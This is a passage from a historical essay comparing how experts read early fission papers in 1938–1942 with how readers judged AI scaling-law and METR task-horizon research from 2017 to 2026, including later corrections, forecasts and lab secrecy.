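Later that year the German chemist Ida Noddack published an objection in *Angewandte Chemie*, a publicly available chemistry journal. She pointed out that Fermi's group had compared their product only with elements close to uranium, so they had not ruled out other elements. She suggested that the nucleus might instead have broken into several large pieces. This was essentially correct, but she did not test it by experiment or give a physical reason why a nucleus would break that way. Physicists ignored her. As late as 1986, Badash and colleagues wrote that speculation about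 splitting heavy elements "seems to have been absent" before fission was discovered.

The neglect of her suggestion is understandable, because in four decades of experiments physicists had only seen small particles come off a heavy nucleus. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent later called discoveries like this premature, meaning that contemporaries cannot connect them to what they already accept. But ignoring the suggestion was still a mistake, because a chemist could have checked it by looking for lighter elements in the irradiated uranium. Instead, between 1935 and 1938, researchers in Berlin and Paris tried to identify as many as sixteen radioactive products and attributed ten of them to elements heavier than uranium.

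In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, were trying to separate what they took to be radium from irradiated uranium. The standard method was to add barium, which is chemically similar and carries the radium along, and then separate the two. The radioactive material stayed with the barium, so they concluded that it was itself barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. In their paper, published in January 1939, they called this conclusion a drastic step that went against all previous experience in nuclear physics, and allowed that a series of unusual coincidences might have misled them.

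Their former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden, worked out the explanation with her nephew Otto Frisch. A neutron could make the nucleus stretch and divide like a drop of liquid. They calculated that each division would release about 200 million electronvolts of energy, compared with a few electronvolts in the most energetic chemical reactions. Frisch confirmed the explanation by experiment on 13 January.

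Physicists recognised the importance of this within days. When Frisch explained it to Niels Bohr, Bohr exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!" At Columbia University, John Dunning's group detected the energy on 25 January, and Dunning wrote in his notebook, "Here is real atomic energy!" The next day he added that the important question was whether the split released neutrons. Badash and colleagues rightly trust this notebook more than the recollections they gathered decades later, although the recollections also describe people thinking of bombs at once.

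Some physicists who understood fission did not see what might follow from it. By his own account, Frisch did not wonder whether fission released neutrons. When a colleague in Copenhagen suggested a chain reaction, Frisch reasoned that natural uranium deposits still existed, so there could not be enough neutrons for one. At Berkeley, according to Luis Alvarez, J. Robert Oppenheimer first "proved" that fission was impossible. Within a few minutes of seeing the experiment, he suggested that fission should also release neutrons, and he was soon talking about power and bombs.

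Szilard's behaviour shows how much depended on the new evidence. In the last days of 1938, after five years of thinking about chain reactions, he wrote to the Admiralty asking it to withdraw his patent, because he had concluded that indium would not work. He did not yet know that Hahn and Strassmann had found the barium. On 26 January 1939 he cabled London to disregard his letter.

### Counting neutrons in 1939

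Fission gave Szilard the process he had lacked, but nobody yet knew how many neutrons it released. Fermi, who had fled Italy and was now also at Columbia, doubted that there would be enough for a chain reaction. When Szilard suggested keeping fission work secret, Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that when Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, asked Fermi what he meant by calling a chain reaction a remote possibility, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

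This exchange comes from one participant's memory, but it fits his other recollections. He said that both men wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, and to Szilard it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, quotes Szilard as saying that they rarely disagreed on scientific or technical matters. So two expert readers with the same evidence could roughly agree on what it showed and still act differently, because they disagreed about which mistake would be worse.

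In March 1939, Joliot's group in Paris and two teams at Columbia independently found that fission releases neutrons. The experiments were difficult because it took many neutrons to cause any fissions, and the researchers then had to detect the few extra ones. The Columbia researchers estimated about two per fission, which made a chain reaction look only just possible. On 22 April the Paris group reported between three and four in *Nature*. The Paris estimate was more influential but less accurate, since the true average is about 2.5.

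Szilard had tried to stop both groups from publishing. He persuaded the Columbia group and physicists elsewhere in America and in Britain and Denmark, but not the French, who doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement and feared losing credit and funding. They also thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. The plan reached them mainly through two Central European refugees, and Weart suggests that they might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American.

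The April paper was openly published and had a large effect. George Thomson in London warned the British government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office about a possible nuclear explosive. A conference on 29 April, a week after publication, decided to secure Germany's uranium stocks. When war broke out in September, Germany was the only major power with a military office devoted solely to the military uses of fission.

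In *Neutron Production and Absorption in Uranium*, Anderson, Fermi and Szilard (1939) examined whether uranium gives out more neutrons than it absorbs, which the first counts had left open. They placed a neutron source in a tank of water containing a dissolved manganese salt. Neutrons made the manganese radioactive, so its activity showed how many slow neutrons were in the water. They compared the manganese's activity when cans in the tank held uranium oxide with its activity when the cans were empty.

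The activity was about 10% higher with uranium in the cans, even though the uranium absorbed about half as many neutrons as the source emitted. So for every 100 neutrons from the source, the uranium absorbed about 50 and released about 60, or 1.2 for each one absorbed. The physicists thought the true figure was perhaps 1.5, because uranium also captured some faster neutrons without splitting. They concluded that a chain reaction could run if something slowed the neutrons down without absorbing many of them, but thought it "quite uncertain" whether water would work.

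The paper appeared in the *Physical Review* on 1 August 1939. A letter to President Roosevelt, dated the next day, warned that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port. Szilard, who had co-written the paper, drafted the letter, and Albert Einstein signed it. The paper presented a careful measurement and an open question, with no hint of how seriously Szilard took the danger.

### How informed readers judged fission in 1939

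Badash and colleagues collected reactions from that year by dozens of scientists, officials and journalists. They found no consensus, even among people who knew the physics well.

| Who | When in 1939 | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists at Caltech | Early in the year | A scientific problem; nobody pursued it |
| George Pegram, Columbia | March | An explosive was unlikely, but the Navy should know |
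| Szilard | Late March | A bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane, but not for a boat |
| Bohr | April | A bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country" |
| Thomson, London | April | Power was an even chance; an explosive was much less likely |
| Igor Tamm, Soviet Union | After the Paris results | A bomb could destroy a city |
| Henry Tizard, British government adviser | By September | Nobody could make a bomb |

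Bohr judged the physics and engineering well, and his estimate of the effort was remarkably good. But he wrongly thought it absurd to expect anyone to separate enough uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that he had identified as the one undergoing fission with slow neutrons. The American project eventually cost about two billion dollars. Bohr had not foreseen that a country at war would be willing to pay that much, and he could not have learned this from any physics paper.

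Public claims about fission varied even more widely. In January the Washington *Evening Star* reported that fission had no present significance as a power source. In the spring William Laurence of the *New York Times* wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole a hundred miles wide. Laurence was right that fission mattered, but his numbers were far less accurate than those of the physicists who were playing it down.

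Badash and colleagues conclude that by the end of 1939 any literate person could have known that atomic bombs were conceivable. Patel's idea of a reader who gets to the report before the rest of the world therefore fits that year badly. Almost everyone interested could see the possibility at about the same time, but they disagreed about how likely the bombs were and how soon they might be built.

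What people would pay is useful evidence of what they believed, as it was with the investors in New Haven. In March 1939 the Navy offered $1,500 for research. In October the Union Carbide and Carbon Company refused to lend Szilard $2,000 worth of graphite. The Radio Corporation of America had no interest in patenting a reactor. After Roosevelt received the Einstein letter in October, he set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which provided $6,000 early in 1940. Fermi himself spent the summer of 1939 studying cosmic rays.

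### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

In 1939, most sceptics' main objection to a bomb was the amount of uranium it would need. Many physicists assumed this would be tons, which would make the bomb useless as a weapon. In June 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist at Birmingham, wrote a paper on the mass needed for a chain reaction. He hesitated to publish it, but went ahead because he thought that a chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely and that separating enough uranium-235 was improbable.

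In the spring of 1940 Peierls and Frisch, who was now also in Birmingham, calculated how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need and got a few kilograms. They reported this in a memorandum to the British government, which kept it secret. Nobody had yet separated that much uranium-235, and the calculation relied on values that others still had to measure. But the result removed the main reason for thinking that no one could build a bomb during the war.

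Among the documents in this history, the Frisch–Peierls memorandum comes closest to Patel's description. It changed what a well-informed reader should expect of a particular technology within a few years, and it reached a few people long before everyone else. British research had been close to stopping, and Badash and colleagues credit the memorandum with reviving it. Yet the memorandum reported no new phenomenon. Frisch and Peierls asked what would happen if somebody had pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium. Other physicists could have answered that question from published work but had mostly dismissed it as impractical.

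By 1941 a British committee had concluded that the United States could build a bomb and had sent the Americans a report saying so, but the chairman of the American uranium committee did not share it. According to Wellerstein, a British emissary came to find out what had happened and persuaded several influential Americans in person, most importantly Vannevar Bush, who ran government war research. Byers identifies the emissary as Mark Oliphant and says he brought the Frisch–Peierls memorandum itself to American physicists' attention. In both accounts, a document that we now regard as decisive had little effect in America until someone argued for it face to face.

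### What Szilard foresaw and what it changed

Katja Grace examined Szilard's reputation for foresight in a 2015 study, which MIRI commissioned to learn whether his story held lessons for advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions and says that nobody had independently vetted them. Grace credited Szilard with correctly predicting that a chain reaction could work, that a bomb based on it would be thousands of times stronger than any then in use, and that such weapons might matter greatly in the conflict with Germany.

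The first two predictions came true almost entirely. The third is harder to judge, because Germany had surrendered by the time the bomb was ready in July 1945. Fear of a German bomb drove much of the Allied work, but the German programme turned out to be far behind.

Szilard was wrong about several more specific things, including the elements and the mechanism. He worried that the bomb would be too heavy for an aeroplane, but aeroplanes dropped both of the bombs used in 1945. He also changed his mind about nuclear power. In 1935 he told a professor that his ideas could cause an industrial revolution, but in January 1939, just after the discovery of fission, he doubted that nuclear power would be worth its cost. He was much better at foreseeing that a technology would matter than at foreseeing how or when.

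Wellerstein calls Szilard half crank and half visionary, and argues that the 1934 patent looks visionary only to someone who ignores everything wrong in it. This seems right about the patent but a little harsh on Szilard, who had identified the one property that a useful reaction must have. When a process with that property appeared, he knew immediately what to measure. Five years of thinking had helped him recognise the importance of somebody else's paper, but he had not predicted its result.

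It is unclear how much difference this made. The patent did not interest the military, and keeping it secret protected nothing important because it contained nothing usable. Grace found that the committee set up after the Einstein letter does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the work, and Wellerstein doubts that the letter much affected the date of the bomb. Badash and colleagues also think that a bomb project would probably have begun for other reasons. Physics World, however, follows the familiar account in which the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Claims about the letter's effect are guesses, because these events happened only once. Ord (2022), who surveyed the bomb's development, warns that such a process might not turn out the same way twice.

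Szilard's efforts at secrecy probably mattered more. Grace concluded that they slowed the German project "in expectation" (on average across the ways events could have gone), though perhaps without affecting the outcome. Weart shows that some of the effort's most important successes came the year after Joliot published, although MIRI's summary says the effort largely ended with that publication.

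### The papers that did not appear

In February 1940 Szilard finished detailed calculations suggesting that a nuclear reactor would work, and asked the *Physical Review* not to print them. Soon afterwards Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite a suitable material for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this result secret, but Pegram eventually persuaded him. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which was much rarer and which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the correct value might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

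A specialist who knew what was missing could recognise an important paper better than the people who had done the work. In May 1940 Louis Turner at Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. According to Weart, Turner had not realised how much this would help someone trying to make a bomb. Szilard did, and persuaded him to delay publication. In June Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley published evidence for the first step of the same process, also without seeing its connection to a bomb. Scientists working on fission, some as far away as Britain, protested at once.

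The protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a voluntary system of review. Journal editors sent him papers on fission, and his committee decided which ones to hold back. Within a few weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published about fission, well before the United States entered the war. From then on even a skilled outside reader could not have found the most informative documents, because specialists were deliberately keeping them out of the journals.

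The removal was itself detectable. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals for recent work on fission and found none. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. The gap could have had other explanations, since the war had moved many physicists to radar and other work, and the countries at war were withholding almost anything of military interest. A reader who didn't know how much had been published on fission in 1939 and early 1940 would have had no reason to notice the gap, but Flyorov knew because he had worked on fission himself.

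## Two AI trend papers: scaling laws in 2020 and task horizons in 2025

Unlike the fission physicists of 1940, the OpenAI researchers made their scaling-law paper public in January 2020, so outsiders could read the same text as the experts. Of the three documents Patel named, it is the fairest test of his claim.

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how these predictions improve as a model gets more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more training text, or more compute (the amount of computation used in training). Most of their models were Transformers, the design behind OpenAI's GPT-2 and its successors.

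### What Kaplan and colleagues measured

The researchers trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three. The researchers then measured each model's loss on pages it had not seen. A loss of *L* means that the model gave the actual next token a geometric average probability of *e*^(−*L*), so a loss of 2.3 corresponds to about 10%.

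When the researchers plotted loss against size on logarithmic axes, the results lay close to a straight line. For a model limited only by its number of parameters, *N*, the line is

*L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076.

Ten times as many parameters cuts the loss by about 16%, since 10^(−0.076) is about 0.84. The formulas for data and compute have the same form but different exponents. The data formula assumes a large enough model, and the compute formula assumes that the developer splits compute optimally between model size and training.

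| What limits the model | Exponent | Cut in loss from a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 11% | about a million times |

The last column shows how large an increase in scale the improvement requires. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local fit to data because different experiments can give different slopes. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that the lines were bending at the top of their range, but they noted that loss must level off before it reaches zero. A cautious reader in 2020 could have trusted the lines to hold for 10 or 100 times more compute, but doubted that they would hold for a million times more.

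The design of the model mattered much less than its size. When the researchers kept the number of parameters fixed and varied the ratio of a Transformer's width to its depth by a factor of 40, the loss hardly changed. Loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with loss on the web pages, so the models were improving on more than one type of text. Anyone who thought that progress in AI came mainly from clever designs should have found these results more surprising than the exponents.

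### From loss to abilities

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as Kaplan's largest model. In January, anyone could have used the formula to predict a loss of about 1.6 for a model of that size, compared with 2.3 for one with 1.5 billion parameters. That drop in loss raises the average probability of the right token from about 10% to about 20%. But the formula does not show what a model with that loss can do, and nobody could have derived from it that GPT-3 would be able to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

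"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" did not establish how loss related to abilities, or how abilities related to anything people would pay for. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged the first gap in their discussion, where they wrote that researchers still had to find out whether lower loss meant better results on language tasks, and that a smooth change in loss could hide large changes in what a model can do.

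OpenAI still lacked that link almost seven years later. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he matched levels of loss to what the models could do:

- At about 0.99, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation.
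- At about 0.91, GPT-4 could usefully reason step by step.
- At about 0.76, after an upgrade, a model began answering open questions in mathematics one after another.

Pachocki stressed that nobody could have predicted that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know which ones. The company measured these losses on its own code, so they aren't comparable with Kaplan's figures for web pages. But they show that even someone with the whole curve and all the models on it can predict the next loss much better than the next ability.

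### The forerunner of 2017

Kaplan and colleagues were not the first to find such laws. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, reported in 2017 that error fell as a power law in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Later researchers credit this earlier work. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024), for example, cites Hestness for the general finding that performance depends predictably on scale, and Kaplan for the laws governing large language models.

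The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, said the Baidu paper should have been the most important of its year. He thinks people forgot it because it had no immediate implication and they were busy discussing Transformers and AlphaZero, a game-playing system. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. A reader who combined the two findings could have inferred that error would keep falling as long as developers kept buying more compute.

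There is a good case that the signal report was Hestness's 2017 paper and that most of its readers missed its significance. Kaplan's 2020 paper added a much wider range of measurements on Transformers and a rule for allocating a compute budget that a laboratory could act on. It also came from a laboratory that was about to build a very large model. People may remember Kaplan's paper better partly because GPT-3 followed it. If so, they are selecting on the outcome, even among papers that all turned out to be right.

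### The wrong rule for model size

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how a developer should divide extra compute between a larger model and more text. They found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, which leaves the amount of text to grow to the power 0.27. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found an exponent of about 0.5 for both. A developer with a hundred times the compute would train a model 29 times larger on 3.5 times the text under Kaplan's rule, but would increase both tenfold under Hoffmann's. Hoffmann's group tested their rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text, and it performed better.

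Two studies in 2024 explained most of the difference. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song pointed out that Kaplan had left out the embedding parameters, which Hoffmann had counted. These parameters form a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. They make up a small share of a large model's parameters but nearly all of a small model's.

Two of the models Kaplan mentions show the effect. The smaller has 2 layers and a width of 128, with about 0.4 million parameters outside the embedding table and 6.6 million in it. The larger has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, with about 1.47 billion parameters outside the table and 80 million in it. The larger model is about 3,750 times the size of the smaller by Kaplan's count, which excludes the table, and about 224 times the size when the table is included.

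Suppose that the amount of text should grow in proportion to the full parameter count, as Hoffmann found, so that it also grows 224 times. Kaplan estimated compute as proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so by his parameter count compute grows 3,750 × 224, or about 840,000 times. The apparent exponent is then log 3,750 / log 840,000, or about 0.60 instead of 0.5. Kaplan's experiments included many even smaller models, for which the distortion is greater. Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann's study under Kaplan's conditions and got exponents close to Kaplan's.

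Tomer Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result by experiment and found three reasons it differed from Hoffmann's. Kaplan had left out the computation in the model's last layer, used a warm-up period, in which training starts gently, that was too long for small models, and not adjusted the training settings to the size of the model. Correcting these one by one led Porian's group to Hoffmann's rule. Hoffmann had suspected a different cause, the schedule on which Kaplan lowered the learning rate, but they found that this wasn't essential to explaining the difference.

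A careful reader in 2020 could not have found these errors without running experiments, but the published exponents gave reason for doubt. If data grows as compute to the power 0.27, then under the data law loss can fall only as compute to the power −0.026 (0.27 × 0.095). Under the compute law it falls twice as fast, as compute to the power −0.050. The two laws cannot both hold indefinitely. Kaplan and colleagues noticed this conflict, estimated very roughly that the two predictions would cross at about a trillion parameters, and suggested that language models might reach their best possible performance around there. But the conflict came at least partly from the rule for model size.

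The mistake mattered more to engineers than to investors. An investor needed to know only that more compute would keep lowering the loss, and that prediction was correct. An engineer who followed the rule would have built models that were too large and trained them on too little text. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens of text per parameter, compared with about twenty for Chinchilla.

### Who acted on the paper

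OpenAI was the first to act on Kaplan's report. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links the report's advice to favour larger models to the development of GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper's first author, Tom Brown, had helped build the software for Kaplan's experiments. The people who acted on the report were insiders, and several of them had written it. They knew about unpublished results and had the money to test the next step.

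Patel described Branwen as one of the few people outside OpenAI in 2020 with a detailed theory of scaling. By his own account, Branwen took about fifteen years to reach it. In the mid-2000s he read Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who argued that once computers were powerful enough, the right methods for AI would follow. He thought this ludicrous because he believed algorithms required deep insight. As datasets and models grew and their uses spread through the 2010s, he came to suspect he had been wrong.

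GPT-3 was the crucial test for Branwen. If scaling were bogus, he reasoned, such a large increase in size should have produced an unimpressive paper. He was convinced within a page or two, when he saw a chart of how well the model learned from a few examples. He recalls other people on Twitter saying the results showed how badly scaling worked, because GPT-3 didn't even beat the best existing systems. This annoyed him enough to write "The Scaling Hypothesis" that year.

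Branwen gave this account in 2024, so hindsight bias may have made it too neat, and the 2020 essay is better evidence. His account supports a narrower claim than Patel's. He had followed the trend for years and knew what result would count against it, but he became sure only after someone else had spent a great deal of money on the experiment. Reading Kaplan's paper in January would have gained him a few months at most.

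Most specialists remained unconvinced for longer. In May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3, Julian Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey, asking researchers in natural language processing about disputed questions in their field. Of the 327 active researchers in the main results, only 17% agreed that existing methods, scaled up with the data and compute that might become available this century, could solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, the researchers had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree.

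The statement goes much further than anything in Kaplan's paper, so the other 83% were not all rejecting scaling laws. Someone could accept every exponent in the paper and still doubt that lower loss would solve every important problem. The gap between 17% and 47% matters more, because even insiders thought strong belief in scaling was almost three times as common as it was. An outsider who asked them what the field believed would have got a badly wrong answer.

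### Scaling in 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024 the main question had become whether scaling would keep improving models. That December, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early believer in scale, told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because the supply of internet text was not growing along with compute. Pretraining is the stage Kaplan studied, in which a model learns to predict text.

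Developers were already putting more compute into two other stages. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the approaches that worked more likely. The other is inference, when someone is using the model. Extra compute there lets the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, combined the two. Kaplan's formulas cover neither stage, so the returns from this extra compute, strong or weak, do not test them.

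Outsiders had argued about pretraining for two years with very little data before Pachocki's post in November 2026 supplied some. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

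Readers stressed different parts of the graph. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the graph as confirmation from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining had not stalled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that loss had been nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and attributed that period's gains to later stages of training. The two readings are compatible. People who said in 2024 that pretraining at OpenAI was yielding little seem to have been right about that period, but wrong if they expected the low yields to continue.

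The flat stretch also counts against relying on loss alone. OpenAI's models became far more useful between 2023 and 2025 while their pretraining loss barely changed, so someone who tracked only loss, as Kaplan did, would have missed most of that improvement.

The graph doesn't show whether Kaplan's law still holds, because it plots loss against date instead of compute. OpenAI attributes the fall in loss in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and partly to automation. Outsiders can't check how much each factor contributed without knowing how much compute each model used. The figures also come from one company's code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out that laboratories train on different mixtures of data and divide text into tokens differently, which makes their losses hard to compare.

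### METR's measure of task length

Kaplan's curves lacked a unit that meant much to people outside the field. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed one in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rated tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then estimated the task length at which a model fails half the time, which they called the model's 50% time horizon.

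They collected 170 tasks, nearly all in software and machine learning. The shortest took a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. Professionals with about five years' experience on average provided more than 800 timed attempts, although for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate the time. Each model attempted each task about eight times. The researchers then fitted

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)),

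where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so a model has an even chance on a task as long as its horizon.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds. A revised version of the paper includes o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and which had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Over the whole period the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. One reason was that models had become better at recovering from mistakes. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of the 31 failed attempts the researchers examined, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32.

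If the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, with a central estimate of mid-2029. (The paper's introduction gives mid-2031 as the later limit.) Progress in 2024 and early 2025 had been faster, and at that pace models could reach a month-long horizon in 2027. But the faster trend was based on only seven models, and the researchers had little confidence in it.

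Unlike Kaplan, Kwa's group put dates on a forecast that anyone could follow, and they published reasons to doubt it. Models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those where conditions change or information is hard to find, but improved on them about as fast as on tidier ones. The group also gave contractors real maintenance tasks from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers, and the models' success matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A two-hour horizon therefore means work that takes a capable newcomer two hours, which an insider may finish in ten or twenty minutes.

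### How the trend held up in 2026

In January, METR (2026) released a revised set of tasks that included more long ones. On this set, the time horizon of models released since 2024 doubled every 89 days. *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary on the revision, put the new pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending.

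In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared her forecast with a later measurement. When she made her forecasts for 2026, the best measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she allowed for faster growth and guessed 24. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so more than half of the doublings she expected for the whole year had already happened.

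The original paper's extrapolations were also too slow, although a reader who extended its trend in 2025 would have been right about the direction. Starting from o3's task horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, a doubling every 207 days gives about five hours by the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The 143-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2024 models gives about eight hours. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in between and the error in each model's estimate is large.

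The tasks then became too short to measure the strongest models reliably. Most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and even in the revised set METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks. In May METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. It warned on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, so for several months the trend had no reliable new points at the top.

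The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, criticised the use of human time as the unit of difficulty. He reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly equally hard for models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In METR's January figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of 60 minutes, so part of the fast growth between them may reflect this easy stretch. It cannot explain the growth after that, because Fithian found that difficulty does rise steadily with the logarithm of human time above 30 minutes.

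*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did much worse at judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations that the models had designed and found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so automatically scored tasks will tend to be those at which models improve fastest.

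### Horizons in real research work

METR's 2025 paper did not quantify how far its results would carry over to ordinary work. The best evidence so far comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) finish real research tasks. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs but only 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

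Ramez Naam used such data to challenge the trend in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculated that agents can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon had grown much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would imply.

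The gap is probably real but easy to overstate. If OpenAI's estimates reflect how long its own researchers would need, much of the gap could come from the difference METR found between newcomers and insiders, with newcomers taking 5 to 18 times as long. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. The gap also depends on the choice of threshold, since by October the agents completed nearly half of tasks ten times longer than Naam's 16 minutes. Their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks almost tripled in seven months.

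But Naam is right that METR's chart alone cannot support a forecast of when AI could replace a month of a professional's work, which is how many people read it. For anyone using the trend to make decisions, this is the most important point. An employer who needs a task done reliably cares about the 80% figure or a higher one, in messy conditions, and on that measure the models of late 2026 are still far below the headline numbers.

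### What the laboratories stopped publishing

Kaplan's 2020 paper reported its model sizes, data, training settings and fitted exponents. In March 2023 OpenAI left the model's size, training compute, hardware, dataset construction and training method out of its GPT-4 report, citing competition and safety. According to Hindustan Times, leading laboratories usually guard pretraining figures as trade secrets. A company that wrote a paper like Kaplan's about today's largest models would probably not publish it.

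Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 scaling-law work with Kaplan and later co-founded Anthropic, has defended this kind of secrecy. In 2026 four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company studying how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), McCandlish said the redacted material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own AI research.

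METR could still publish its conclusions. Scores on Anthropic's internal index of ability had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement because Anthropic has withheld much of the relevant evidence.

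The silence is less complete than the one Flyorov noticed in the physics journals. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had been made, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. OpenAI has published its loss figures and its agents' success rates, and Google has released a similar chart of task lengths. But the companies choose which figures to release and when. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures in the same post where he asked other developers to agree on limits based on loss, so readers have to consider that the company wanted the data to support its proposal.

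## Comparable reports that failed, were overlooked or were overrated

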